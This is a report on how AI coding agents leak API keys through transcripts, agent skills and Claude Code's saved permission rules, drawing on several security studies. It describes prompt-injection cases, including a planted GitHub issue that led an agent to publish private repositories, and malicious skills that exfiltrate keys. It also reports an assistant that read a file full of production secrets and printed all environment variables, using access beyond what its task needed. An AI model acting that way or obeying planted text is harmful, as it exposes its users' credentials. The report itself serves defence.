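# Leaked credentials in AI agents that hold many API keys

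## API keys, agents and the copies a transcript makes

An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. An API key is a secret string that a program sends to an online service to prove that it may use the service. Weather services, payment processors and companies that run language models all issue API keys to their customers. The service checks the key against its records and refuses the request if it does not recognise the key. Otherwise, it does the work and charges the account to which the key belongs. Google Cloud's *API Keys Overview* describes the simplest form, in which the program adds the key to the end of a web address and Google uses it to assign the request to a customer's quota and bill. A credential is any secret that grants access, including API keys, passwords, access tokens and private keys.

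Most API keys are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, without further proof of identity. Jones and Hardt (2012) define the term in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, a standard for one common family of access tokens. In their example, the program sends one line of text, the word "Bearer" followed by the token, and the server requires nothing else. The alternative is a cryptographic key that stays on the owner's machine and signs each request, so a copied request contains nothing reusable. Jones and Hardt also advise against putting a token in a web address, as Google's plain form does with its key, because servers are likely to log the address. Secrets have long ended up in records kept for other purposes.

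A key's scope, the actions and resources it permits, limits what a thief can do with it. A mail token may allow reading but not sending, and a database password may open a single table or the whole server. IBM's *What is an API key?* explains that a developer can also restrict a key to particular internet addresses or applications. Such a key is no longer a pure bearer token. A credential may also have an expiry, a time after which the service refuses it. The sample token in Jones and Hardt's standard lasts 3,600 seconds and comes with a refresh token, a second credential that the program exchanges for a new access token. Many API keys never expire, so the owner has to act. Rotation replaces a credential with a new one, and revocation makes the old one stop working. If a developer rotates a key by putting a new one in the program but doesn't revoke the old one, a thief can still use the old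 one.

### How an agent comes to hold twenty credentials

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, running commands and using online services. The harness is the software around the model that runs its commands, keeps its records and asks a person for approval.

Suppose a small software company has an agent that answers mail, edits code, queries the customer database and pays for cloud servers. The agent needs an access token and a refresh token for the mailbox. For code, it needs a token for GitHub (the site that hosts the company's code), an SSH key for logging in to servers, a token for publishing packages and one for the build system. It also needs passwords for the live, test and reporting databases, a key for each of the company's two cloud accounts, one for its domain names and one for its payment service. The model the agent runs on and a backup model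 need a key each. With one credential each for team chat, the issue tracker, web search, error monitoring and maps, the agent holds twenty credentials.

Agents hold many credentials that nobody decided to give them. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes how coding agents inherit whatever credentials are already in a developer's environment, such as an SSH key, a GitHub token and a cloud profile. The developer obtained these for personal use, and they often carry far broader rights than the agent's task requires.

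Agents also use keys through connectors. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI assistants to reach outside services through small programs called MCP servers. For *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) collected the README files of 5,205 open-source projects and had a language model sort them. About 88% of the servers required credentials. About 53% relied on static API keys or access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a framework that can issue short-lived tokens. These figures are rough because the model classified servers from their descriptions rather than their code, and it put 26.4% of them in an "unknown" category. Skverer, whose employer sells credential management for agents, doubts the precision of the 88% figure. Still, the gap between static keys and OAuth is wide enough that static keys would remain more common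 even if many servers were misclassified.

An agent's tools often get these credentials from environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. Skverer found that 79% of API keys reached MCP servers this way. The values often come from a .env file, a plain text list of names and secrets in the project folder, or from the harness's configuration file. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports the pattern in the official MCP servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab. *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026), a review of 14 AI tools by the security vendor Netwrix, includes a sample configuration file with a GitHub token, an Azure token, a Slack token and a production database password a few lines apart. Netwrix also found that the coding assistant Cline keeps such a file where the code editor's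 synchronisation feature uploads it to GitHub's cloud.

A vault, which keeps credentials encrypted and releases or applies them under set rules, is the tidier option, but it does not necessarily keep a key off the agent's machine. The program that Skverer's company released alongside the study fetches a key from a vault and places it in the MCP server's environment variables, where it is plain text again.

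### One key's path through a session

A session transcript records the prompts, replies, tool calls and tool outputs in an agent's session. The context is the text the model receives at each step, usually most of the transcript so far. A key in a file or an environment variable is in neither until something prints it.

A routine command can print a key into a session log. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes the kind of case that an audit of these logs can find. While an experiment is running on a developer's machine, a debugging step calls `ps`, which lists running programs and the commands that started them. The experiment's start command uses the variable `AZURE_OPENAI_KEY` if it has a value, and otherwise falls back to a key that someone typed out in full. The process listing therefore includes that key, although nobody asked for it and the task did not require it. The paper adds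 that scanners that look for a plain "name equals key" line can easily miss a key in a fallback like this.

The harness now appends the ps listing to the context, because the model has to see what its command did. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces many leaks to the same mechanism, but with debug messages instead of ps output.

The harness also writes the listing to a transcript file on the local disk. In the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic warns that these files are unencrypted, that only the operating system's file permissions protect them, and that if a tool reads a .env file or a command prints a credential, the value goes into the session file. In *Blacklight*, Kramer (2026) mapped what Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity leave on a computer and found that all four leave session records, which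 may contain commands with credentials in them.

The key next leaves the machine when the harness sends the conversation to the model host, the company that runs the model on its servers. By default, the host's interface does not keep the conversation between requests, so the harness has to resend it. Anthropic tells developers to send the full history each time. If the key appears in the output of step 5 of a 60-step session, the next 55 requests include it unless the harness trims the history first. Anthropic has begun to offer an alternative, still in beta, that stores the conversation on its side for a short time and accepts only the new messages. The harness then sends the key only once, but the host keeps it between requests.

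Xia and Park note that model hosts can also retain, log or cache requests, even when they do not train on them. They cite a fault in ChatGPT that let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Retention periods depend on the customer's contract and settings. Those below are the defaults for Claude Code, from its local-storage documentation and Anthropic's *Data usage*.

| Copy | How long it stays |
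|---|---|
| Transcript file on the user's disk | 30 days |
| Transcript of a session in the Claude desktop app | No limit, unless the user sets one |
| Notes that the agent keeps between sessions, if the key got into them | Until the user deletes them; the automatic cleanup skips them |
| Heap snapshot (a dump of the program's memory for debugging) | Until the user deletes it by hand; the cleanup and the purge command both skip it |
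| Anthropic's servers, business customer | 30 days; nothing for organisations with zero data retention |
| Anthropic's servers, consumer who allows training | 5 years |
| Transcript that the user sends with the feedback command | 5 years |

The product's deletion schedule doesn't apply to copies stored elsewhere. A nightly backup of the laptop copies the transcript file, and so does a company's logging system if the harness reports to one. Users also have good reasons to keep transcripts longer than the default. Willison (2025), a software developer, had 379 MB of Claude Code transcripts, objected to losing them after 30 days, and showed readers how to set the retention period to 99,999 days, or about 274 years.

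A developer who spots the key and deletes the transcript file removes only one of several copies, some of which are held by other companies. On machines that the credential-stealing malware Shai-Hulud 2 had infected in late 2025, GitGuardian, a firm that searches for leaked secrets, found each live secret in roughly eight different places on average. That count covers everything the malware collected, not just agent records, and 59% of the machines were automated build machines rather than people's workstations. *Attackers already know the secrets are on your developers’ machines. Do you?* (Help Net Security) describes a GitGuardian sample of developers' machines that held 150 secrets each on average, many of them in coding agents' history files. The sample can't be used to estimate the average for developers in general. Deleting files doesn't remove copies that somebody has already taken,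 but revoking the key makes every copy useless at once, including those that nobody has found.

### Five stages from introduction to persistence

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) divide such a leak into five stages in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. They work at Corvic AI, which makes a vault for agents' credentials.

1. Introduction: a message, source file, tool definition or configuration file contains a reusable secret.
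2. Propagation: the context, the conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages duplicate it.
3. Trigger: prompt injection, a malicious tool response or an ordinary model error leads to disclosure or misuse.
4. Execution: a credential with broad rights allows someone to read, write, delete, publish, run up computing bills or move on to other systems.
5. Persistence: a long-lived bearer token goes on working away from the agent, the user and the company it came from.

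Prompt injection is text that an outsider plants in material an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent follow the outsider's instructions. It works because the model receives its user's instructions and the outside material as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

In the ps case, typing the key into the start command is the introduction stage, and copying it to the disk and the model host is the propagation stage. No one has been harmed at that point, and perhaps no one will be. A case can also skip stages. Ganesan recounts a 2025 incident in which someone posted a malicious issue (a public bug report) in a GitHub repository. An agent read it, went through the user's private repositories and published their contents in a public pull request. The attacker never saw a key and didn't need one, because the agent held a single token that covered every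 repository the user could reach and used it to act on the planted text.

The third stage fits some thefts poorly. Kenney and colleagues list only triggers that involve the model or its tools, but a thief whose malware reads transcript files off the disk needs none of them, because any copy from the second stage is enough. The stage covers these thefts if "trigger" means whatever brings an outsider to a copy, or to an agent that holds the key.

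The division is most useful for sorting defences. Kenney and colleagues argue that a system can rule out the first two stages by design if no reusable key ever enters the text the model sees or the environment where its code runs. They support this with a small test of Corvic's own vault. They also say that keeping the key from the agent does not solve execution and persistence, because the agent can still carry out a destructive operation that the key permits.

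### Blast radius

The blast radius of a leak is everything an attacker can reach or damage with the leaked credentials, including through any other credentials they find along the way. Its size depends on how many keys leak, what each key permits, and how long each one works.

The number of keys exposed depends on where the leak occurs. The process listing exposed one key. A command that prints all environment variables would expose every key stored there, and anyone who obtains a configuration file like the one Netwrix describes gets access to the code, the chat and the database. A thief can also use a leaked key to find others. GitGuardian finds that private code repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets, so someone who steals a token that reads a company's private code has a fair chance of finding more keys there.

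Counting an agent's keys gives a misleading picture of the risk because keys differ in scope, which is what each one permits. Of the twenty credentials in the example, the maps key may let a thief do little more than run up a bill, while a cloud administrator's key could let them delete the servers and their backups. Kramer similarly notes that the files agents leave behind can give an intruder anything from background information to direct access to connected systems, depending on the validity and permissions of what the intruder finds there.

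Credential lifetimes vary widely, even within one product. Netwrix reports that Claude Code's access tokens expire after about an hour, but that its refresh tokens can keep producing new ones until the user revokes them. The token Claude Code issues for automated builds lasts a year. A key with no expiry date works until someone revokes it, and often no one does. When GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026.

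## How keys enter the transcript: a study of 17,022 agent skills

An agent skill is a package of written instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, such as sorting invoices or collecting posts from a website. The instructions are usually in a text file called SKILL.md and cover when to use the skill and which commands to run. The harness adds them to the context, the model writes a command that follows them, and the harness runs the command on the user's machine with the user's permissions. Developers share skills through public marketplaces.

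Many harnesses run a skill's scripts directly in the user's environment, where the scripts can read environment variables, .env files and cloud credentials without separate approval for each credential. If the small company's agent with twenty credentials installed a weather skill, that skill could read the payment key.

In a study released in April 2026, Chen and colleagues examined what skills do with this access. They randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a large open marketplace, as of 12 February 2026. They found that 520 of these (3.1%) leaked credentials, with 1,708 separate issues among them. They define a leak as the exposure of a credential to any recipient or channel that the skill neither declares nor needs for its stated job. Careless developers wrote 437 of the leaking skills, and attackers wrote the other 83.

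### How the researchers searched

The researchers began with static extraction, which means examining files without running them. They dropped 8,343 skills, about half the sample, because a keyword search found no mention of credentials in them. For the rest, a program parsed the source code and checked whether a credential went into a function that sends data over the network, writes a log or saves a file. Another filter searched the instructions for passages that paired a word like "token" with a verb like "send" or "store", and for phrases typical of prompt injection. These steps left 3,156 candidates.

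The researchers then ran each candidate with Claude Code in an isolated container with mock credentials. Each mock credential carried a marker unique to the skill, so they could trace any copy to that skill. Every skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times on material with planted text, such as a web page with an instruction to output the API key. The researchers sent 1,427 skills to human review because they showed signs of a leak in at least two of the ordinary runs or at least one of the runs with planted text.

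Finally, three reviewers compared each skill's documented behavior with its behavior in the sandbox. They cleared 907 skills because those skills had used credentials only as declared. Sending a key to the service that issued it, for example, is normal use.

### Ten leakage patterns

Chen and colleagues sorted the issues into four patterns of carelessness and six of attack.

| Pattern | Origin | What it covers | Issues |
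|---|---|---|---|
| Information exposure | Carelessness | Console logs, debug output, replies from services | 1,007 |
| Hard-coded credentials | Carelessness | Keys written into source code, documentation or configuration files | 249 |
| Insecure storage | Carelessness | Keys in command-line arguments or web addresses | 110 |
| Artifact leakage | Carelessness | Keys left in shell history, temporary files or caches | 5 |
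| Remote exploitation | Attack | Backdoors through which an outsider runs commands | 176 |
| Defense evasion | Attack | Encoding that hides what the code does | 116 |
| Credential compromise | Attack | Tricking users, or stealing environment variables and SSH keys | 28 |
| Data exfiltration | Attack | Keyloggers and code that sends data to the attacker | 12 |
| Resource hijacking | Attack | Programs that mine cryptocurrency on the user's machine | 4 |
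| Persistence | Attack | Repeated contact with the attacker's server, or added login keys | 1 |

The total of 1,708 is not a count of exposed keys, because it includes cryptocurrency miners, which don't leak credentials by themselves, and encoding, which hides an attack. More than a third of the malicious skills combined several patterns. One skill, presented as a cryptocurrency trading tool, used encoded text to hide a command that downloaded a program from the attacker's server. The program showed a fake macOS password prompt and monitored the clipboard for keys.

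The careless patterns are more ordinary. One web-scraping skill contained its developer's own session cookie and attached it to every request, so everyone who installed the skill used the developer's login. A skill for packaging Mac applications wrote a private signing key to a temporary folder that other programs on the machine could read. The insecure storage pattern includes typing a key into a command, as someone had done in Xia and Park's process listing.

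About 72% of the skills with hard-coded credentials came from projects whose change history mentioned an AI coding tool. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that such tools spread insecure habits. The inference is weak without the same percentage for skills that had no hard-coded keys, because AI tools may have helped write most skills of either kind. Radware's *The New .env*, a security vendor's study of keys in coding agents' instruction files, found that a person rather than an AI tool had typed in the key in more than eight out of ten cases. Agents read these files at the start of every session, so a key in one of them enters the context before the agent runs any commands.

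### From a print statement to the context

Information exposure accounts for 73.5% of the 1,371 issues that came from carelessness and 59% of all 1,708 issues. It is by far the largest pattern in both counts, and it affected 352 of the 437 carelessly written skills.

Most of the leakage comes from debug logging. Programmers often have a script print the values it is working with so they can see where something goes wrong. When they run the script by hand, the output appears in their own terminal. A harness instead adds all the output to the context, as it did with the process listing.

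This short Python script, written for illustration, fetches a company's invoices:

```python
import os, requests
from settings import INVOICES_URL

headers = {"Authorization": "Bearer " + os.environ["INVOICE_API_KEY"]}
print("Requesting invoices with", headers)
reply = requests.get(INVOICES_URL, headers=headers)
print(reply.json())
```

The developer followed the usual advice to keep the key out of the source code, so a scanner that searches the file for keys would find only a variable name. But when the script runs, Python fills in the value. The first print statement then writes out the whole header, including the key, and the second prints the invoices.

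Suppose a user asks the agent which invoices are overdue. The harness runs the script and appends the output of both print statements to the context, although the task needs only the second. The model lists the overdue invoices, and the user sees a correct answer with no key in it. But the key is now in the session transcript, and the model host has received it too.

Chen and colleagues found a real case in a skill for Google Workspace, Google's office software, where a logging line printed both the access token and the refresh token. In the sandbox, they confirmed that a planted instruction could extract the tokens from the context. An attacker only needs the agent to read a page or an email of theirs later in the same conversation, and doesn't have to break into the machine or alter the skill.

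### Why the text and the code belong together

In 397 of the 520 skills (76.3%), the leak depended on both the written instructions and the code. Another 107 leaked through code alone, and 16 through instructions alone, by prompt injection.

The instructions matter because the same line of code can be harmless in one skill and steal credentials in another. A script that reads a token and sends it to a web address may be logging in to a service, but whether it should depends on what the skill is for. One malicious skill's description offered weather forecasts, while its code read the user's credential file and sent the contents to an attacker. Code that looks unremarkable by itself, such as a function that forwards whatever it receives, can also cause a leak if the instructions tell the agent to give it the user's password.

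Chen and colleagues conclude that neither a skill's description nor its code alone reveals the exposure in these 397 skills, but their search suggests that this is too absolute. Only 111 of the 3,156 candidates triggered both the text filter and the code filter, so at least 286 of the 397 skills reached the sandbox after triggering just one. A scanner that reads only code can find many leaking skills, but it will also flag far more harmless ones. The researchers needed the descriptions and the sandbox runs to tell them apart.

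### Exploitability and repair

According to Chen and colleagues, 466 of the 520 skills (89.6%) leaked credentials while running normally, without special privileges. The other 54 had keys in their published source code but didn't expose them when they ran. Program output was the most common channel, exposing credentials in 394 skills, and 68 skills sent credentials to addresses that attackers controlled.

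The figure of 89.6% is hard to reconcile with the sandbox results. The researchers classed 237 skills as leaking only under attack. These skills leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs, but leaked a credential when the material contained planted instructions. The other 283 skills, or 54%, leaked consistently without an attacker. The paper does not explain the difference. Even the lower figure is bad for an owner of keys, because a skill in that group can put a key in the transcript during ordinary use.

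"Exploitable" here means only that a secret can get out by a certain path. The sandbox held mock credentials, so the runs do not show that anyone stole a real one. The hard-coded keys were real strings in public files, but the researchers do not describe testing whether they still worked.

Chen and colleagues reported all 520 skills to SkillsMP, which began to act within 48 hours and has since removed the 83 malicious ones. Developers fixed 91.6% of the hard-coded cases. The paper gives no fix rate for the larger problem, the 352 skills that exposed credentials in their output. Chen and colleagues recommend that harnesses redact recognisable credentials from program output before it reaches the model, so that protection does not depend on each developer's care.

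Developers often copy a whole project into their own repository, creating a fork. Deleting a leaked credential from the original project doesn't remove it from existing forks. The researchers found deleted credentials in more than 50 forks, and only revoking those credentials makes them useless. Malicious code spread in the same way, with one attack program appearing in 330 files across 70 repositories, under 15 different skill names.

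### A lower count on another marketplace

A later study found far fewer printed credentials. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, examined all 48,682 skills that the marketplace ClawHub held in March 2026. Their scanner flagged 433 skills in which a print statement appeared near a sign of a credential. When they read the code, they found that only 22 printed a real secret. The others printed things like a host name, the name of a credential or a masked preview. Based on a sample of the less obvious cases, they estimate that there were about 125 more leaks.

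Together, these make up about 0.3% of ClawHub, compared with the 2.1% of Chen and colleagues' sample that had the information exposure pattern. The estimate of 125 has a large sampling error, but even its upper end would raise ClawHub's share to only about 0.6%.

Differences in method probably explain part of the gap. Li and colleagues note that running a skill also reveals secrets that exist only at run time, such as a token that a service returns after login. Chen and colleagues may also have counted more loosely, since their description of the pattern mentions user IDs alongside tokens.

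The marketplaces differ as well. According to *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), ClawHub scans skills for security problems and has a language model check how they handle credentials, whereas SkillsMP publishes no evaluations. In the *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) sample, publishers averaged 1.7 listings on ClawHub and 4.1 on SkillsMP, so one careless developer can add several leaking skills to a SkillsMP count. Chen and colleagues give a margin of error below one percentage point, but it covers only extrapolation from their sample to the rest of SkillsMP, so the 3.1% should not be used as an estimate for agent skills in general.

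It may also be too low for SkillsMP itself. The code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript, followed credentials only within a single function, and lost track of a key that the script first copied into another variable. Each sandbox run stopped after two minutes, so code that waited longer never ran, and neither did code that needed an unusual condition.

The share of skills that leak keys also doesn't measure the share of sessions affected. *After the Party* (2026) found that the top 10% of ClawHub's skills received about 47% of all downloads. If usage on SkillsMP is similarly uneven, a leak in one popular skill could matter more than leaks in hundreds that nobody installs. *After the Party* also found that ClawHub nearly doubled in size within 91 days in 2026, so a count from February or March of that year describes a market that has since changed a good deal.

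### One token, ten sessions

An agent can also print secrets without any skill, through commands the model writes itself. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports a case the security company NordLayer observed. A quality assurance engineer asked an AI coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The assistant needed one credential, an access token for GitLab, a code-hosting site. The project's instructions directed it to a configuration file that held the token.

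The file also contained production passwords, a token for the company's human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an external AI service. Then, while working in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it printed all the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords and tokens. Afterward, the assistant wrote that it had leaked secrets into the session's output and recommended rotating them.

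NordLayer has an interest in this case because it sells AI Scout, the monitoring product that recorded the session. AI Scout can warn about sensitive prompts, redact them or block them, according to TechRadar's *'What companies are facing today is an AI zoo'*. A single case can't show how often assistants behave this way, and TechRadar does not report that anyone misused the credentials. The behaviour is still plausible because it required no attack or malfunction. Printing a file is the simplest way to find a value in it, and the project's instructions would have sent the assistant to the same place in every new session.

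The assistant could have used the token without reading it. A shell, the program that runs typed commands, can load the configuration file and insert the token wherever a command contains the variable's name. The model writes only `$GITLAB_TOKEN`, and the value stays out of the transcript unless a program prints it. If the engineer's team had kept the GitLab token in its own file, reading that file would have exposed one credential rather than the whole collection. A separate file would not have protected the environment variables, which any command the assistant ran could print.

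## Keys that Claude Code saved and developers published

Claude Code asks the user before it runs most shell commands. Because the prompts come often, it also offers the answer "Yes, and don't ask again". The Hacker News' *Claude Code's "Don't Ask Again" File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) explains that Claude Code then writes a rule to `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder, and commands that match the rule run without a prompt in later sessions. Some rules cover a pattern, such as every command that begins with `npm test`. Others contain one exact command, and if that command includes a password, the file stores it in plain text.

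This line is shortened from an example in GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file*, and its token is a dummy:

```json
"Bash(curl --header \"PRIVATE-TOKEN: glpat-EXAMPLEdummyTOKEN1234\" \"$ISSUES_URL\")"
```

Bash is the shell, and curl is a program that sends web requests. The user only meant to let the agent fetch a list of issues, but the file now holds a bearer token that also works for everything else in its scope. The token may well have come from the agent's context, since an agent that has read a configuration file, as the assistant in NordLayer's case did, can copy a value from it into its next command. The rule stays in the file permanently, even after Claude Code deletes the transcript, which it does after 30 days by default.

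Christian (2026), in *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config*, describes opening his settings to fix a connector and finding 37 credentials among the commands he had approved.

Users have reported the problem since August 2025, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. In November 2026 the software security company Apiiro reproduced it with Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's latest models. Apiiro attributes the behaviour to Claude Code rather than to the model, because Claude Code writes the rule. However, if the model always wrote `$GITLAB_TOKEN` instead of the token's value, Claude Code would have no secret to save.

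### Why the ignore rule stays behind

Git, the program most developers use to record versions of their code, can skip files that should stay private. A developer can list these files in the project's `.gitignore` file, which everyone who copies the project gets, or in a global excludes file, which applies to all of that developer's projects on one computer.

The first time Claude Code writes `settings.local.json` inside a git repository, it adds the filename to the user's global excludes file, and it never changes the project's `.gitignore`. Apiiro's report, as quoted in Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*, lists the cases this misses. The rule may not exist if the folder was not yet a repository when Claude Code wrote the file. If the developer moves the folder to another computer, the settings file moves without the rule. Git also keeps tracking any file that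 someone has already committed (saved into the project's recorded history), regardless of the ignore rules.

Anthropic's *Settings reference* describes a second file, `.claude/settings.json`, for project settings. Teams commit this file on purpose, so everyone who can read the repository can see any approved command saved there.

### What Apiiro found on public GitHub

In early November 2026, Apiiro searched public GitHub and found 104,185 copies of `settings.local.json` in 103,617 repositories. Of these copies, 1,122 (1.1%) contained at least one secret, and together they contained 1,379 distinct secrets.

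Apiiro counted a value as a secret if it matched a known key format, or if it was a password or token that appeared next to the address of a public server. An AI reviewer also had to confirm each one. These conditions exclude most placeholders, but also passwords for servers on private networks, which an intruder already inside the network could use.

More than a third of the secrets gave direct access to a database. These included 379 database passwords and 122 service-role keys for Supabase, a database hosting company. A service-role key bypasses the rules that limit which rows each user can see. Apiiro also found 43 SSH logins for public servers, some for the root account, which has full control of the server. It found another 42 tokens for GitHub, GitLab and the package registry npm, and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. Most of the files belonged to individual developers, but 63 organisations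 were affected. One database vendor had published its administrator-level cloud key, and another file held the owner password for a database of medical records.

Apiiro did not test whether any of these credentials worked, and it does not say whether anyone has misused them. One organisation it notified confirmed that its key had been live. In half of the affected repositories, the file had been public for at least 217 days, which gave thieves plenty of time to find the other credentials.

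Some reports lead with a larger total of 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, which includes secrets found outside the current copies of `settings.local.json`. According to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026), 1,160 of them came from file histories, shared settings files and saved agent transcripts. Older versions of `settings.local.json` account for 734 of those, and the other two sources account for the remaining 426.

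| Where the secrets were | Distinct secrets |
|---|---|
| Current copies of `settings.local.json` | 1,379 |
| Only in older versions of that file | 734 |
| Shared settings files and saved transcripts (by subtraction) | 426 |
| Total | 2,539 |

Transcripts therefore contributed at most 426 secrets, and probably a good deal fewer, because 298 of the 76,011 shared settings files that Apiiro examined also contained secrets. This number is weak evidence of how often transcripts contain keys, because a transcript gets onto GitHub only if somebody saves it in the project and commits it, which most people have no reason to do.

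### The same file in published packages

Seven months earlier, Lakera, a security firm owned by Check Point, had found the file in another public location, the npm packages that developers publish to share JavaScript code. The publishing command bundles the project folder without applying the developer's global git excludes, so Claude Code's precaution does not keep the file out of the package.

Lakera's *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys* credits Kirill Efimov with first noticing the file inside published packages. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that a larger search then found the file in 428 of roughly 46,500 packages. Thirty-three of those files, spread across 30 packages, contained credentials. TechTalks calls the credentials live, but iTnews says only that Lakera found them, so some of the 33 files may not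 have held working keys.

About 7.7% of Lakera's 428 files contained credentials, seven times the share in Apiiro's search. The difference is too large to be due to chance, even with so few files. The two firms may have counted different things as credentials. People who publish packages may also approve more commands that contain tokens, because publishing requires one. Most settings files on developers' machines have never been published, so neither percentage is a good estimate for all of them.

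IT Brief UK reports that the researchers advise developers who publish to npm to add the `.claude` folder to npm's own exclusion file (`.npmignore`), do a dry run to see what a package will contain, and check the versions already published.

### Are agents to blame for the wider rise?

Apiiro's numbers are tiny compared with the total for GitHub. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counted about 28.6 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than the year before, according to Fiddler AI's *How To Prevent Coding Agent Credential Exposure in Production Pipelines*. That is around 20,000 times the number Apiiro found in the current settings files. The two counts cover different periods and use different detectors, but correcting for those differences would not bring them close.

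GitGuardian also compared how often commits, which are saved sets of changes, leaked secrets. Claude Code normally adds a line to its commits that names Claude as co-author. Security Ledger (2026) reports that about 3.2% of the Claude Code commits leaked a secret, compared with a baseline of 1.5% across GitHub.

A commit with Claude's name on it is about twice as likely to contain a secret, which is useful to anyone deciding where to scan first. This doesn't show that Claude Code caused the difference, and Security Ledger also cautions against that reading. Neither the developers who use Claude Code nor their projects are a random sample. Someone building a chatbot needs a key for a model host, unlike someone writing a sorting library, and eight of the ten fastest-growing types of leaked secret in GitGuardian's report were tied to AI services. Some users are also new to programming. *Leaking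 Secrets in the Age of AI*, by the cloud security firm Wiz, describes people who build software mainly by prompting and don't know how to handle secrets.

Commit size could matter as much. If agents write longer commits, each commit has more lines that could contain a key. Suppose every 100 lines of code have a 1.5% chance of containing a secret, whoever writes them. A 100-line commit would leak 1.5% of the time, and a 215-line commit 3.2%. That would produce the whole gap even if the agent were exactly as careful as a person.

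The comparison could also understate the effect of AI tools, because the baseline presumably includes commits that people made with AI help but without a co-author line. If AI tools make leaks more likely, those commits raise the baseline. A better test would compare leaks per line in similar projects by the same developers before and after they adopted an agent.

The cause of the leaks through the "don't ask again" file is clear, because Apiiro could reproduce them, but they are too few to explain the doubling. Apiiro found 2,113 secrets in all current and past versions of the file, which turned up in 103,617 repositories. If Claude Code made only ten commits in each of those repositories, that is about a million commits, and a gap of 1.7 percentage points would mean some 17,000 extra commits with leaks. Most of the gap probably comes from something more ordinary, such as keys written directly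 into code.

GitGuardian's counts also leave out private code, where secrets are more common. It found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. A company that kept its settings files private may still have exposed its passwords to every employee and agent that can read the code.

### What secret scanners catch

Many companies rely on secret scanners, programs that search files for credentials and report any they find. Apiiro ran two popular scanners on the 1,122 files that it knew contained secrets. Gitleaks flagged 564 of them and TruffleHog flagged 643, but both missed 215.

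The two tools therefore both flagged only 300 of the files. A team that used just gitleaks would miss half of the files, one that used just TruffleHog would miss 43%, and one that used both would miss 19%. The true miss rates may be higher, because the comparison counts a file as caught even if the scanner overlooked a second password in it. The comparison also leaves out any secrets that Apiiro's own method missed.

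Scanners mostly look for strings formatted like keys. GitLab's personal tokens, for example, begin with `glpat-`, and many other keys are long random strings. *How Bad Can It Git* (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019), the first large study of secrets on GitHub, already used this approach. It focused on private key files and on 11 services whose API keys have distinctive formats, which helped keep its detection conservative.

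A password that a person chose has no such shape. In the command `PGPASSWORD=bluebird7 psql`, which opens a database, the secret looks like any other word. A scanner could flag whatever follows `PGPASSWORD=`, but the option `-p` introduces a password in mysql and a port number in ssh, so flagging every `-p` would raise many false alarms. Apiiro reports that both tools usually miss such passwords, along with bearer tokens in curl commands.

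Scanners can also miss new kinds of API key because they don't recognize the format yet. Security Ledger cites the AI company DeepSeek as an example of a vendor whose credentials existing detection misses, and reports that GitGuardian found more than 113,000 leaked DeepSeek keys in public repositories in 2025. A scanner's maker can fix this by adding the format, but detecting passwords inside commands requires a tool that can interpret the command, which is presumably why Apiiro added an AI reviewer.

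Scanning earlier helps with the keys that scanners recognise. In March 2026, GitHub (2026) began a public preview that lets a coding agent send its changes to GitHub's scanner before committing them. The agent does this when the user's prompts or instructions tell it to, so a team has to put the request in its standing instructions or remember to ask.

GitLab's guide gives a push rule, available on its paid plans, that rejects any push that adds a file called `.claude/settings.local.json`. Because the rule matches the file's name, it doesn't need to recognize what a password looks like. However, it checks only newly added files, so changes to a copy that git already tracks still go through. A rule set for a group of projects also applies only to projects created afterwards, so each older project needs its own.

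### Anthropic's reply

Apiiro shared its findings with Anthropic before publishing them. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, responded on the forum Hacker News. He said that Claude Code had never removed secrets from what it saved, and that his team would try out ways to prevent the leak, including basic secret scanning. He also argued that Claude Code makes git ignore the file when it creates it, so people must have created and checked in the published copies by hand.

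The commit records don't fit that account well. Apiiro traced 1,105 of the affected repositories, and in 539 of them a commit with Claude as co-author had changed the file. Apiiro concludes that Claude often commits the file itself. The co-author line doesn't show who decided to commit it, since a user may have told Claude to commit everything in the folder. But git normally skips ignored files even then, so the ignore rule in these repositories was probably missing or added too late to work.

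Cherny recommended that developers use Claude Code's auto mode instead of keeping permission rules that list allowed and forbidden commands. When a reader pointed out that the same exposure could happen in auto mode, he answered, "Yeah good catch." His team plans to try changes that include making auto mode catch commands with secrets in them. Even if that works, it will not remove the rules people have already saved.

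He also recommended turning on the secret scanning that GitHub and other hosts provide. That makes sense for keys with a known format, but the scanner results suggest it would miss many database passwords. Claude Code could fix the problem more directly by adding the file to each project's `.gitignore`. GitLab's guide calls this the simplest remedy and says Claude Code should have done it.

### Cleaning up history and forks

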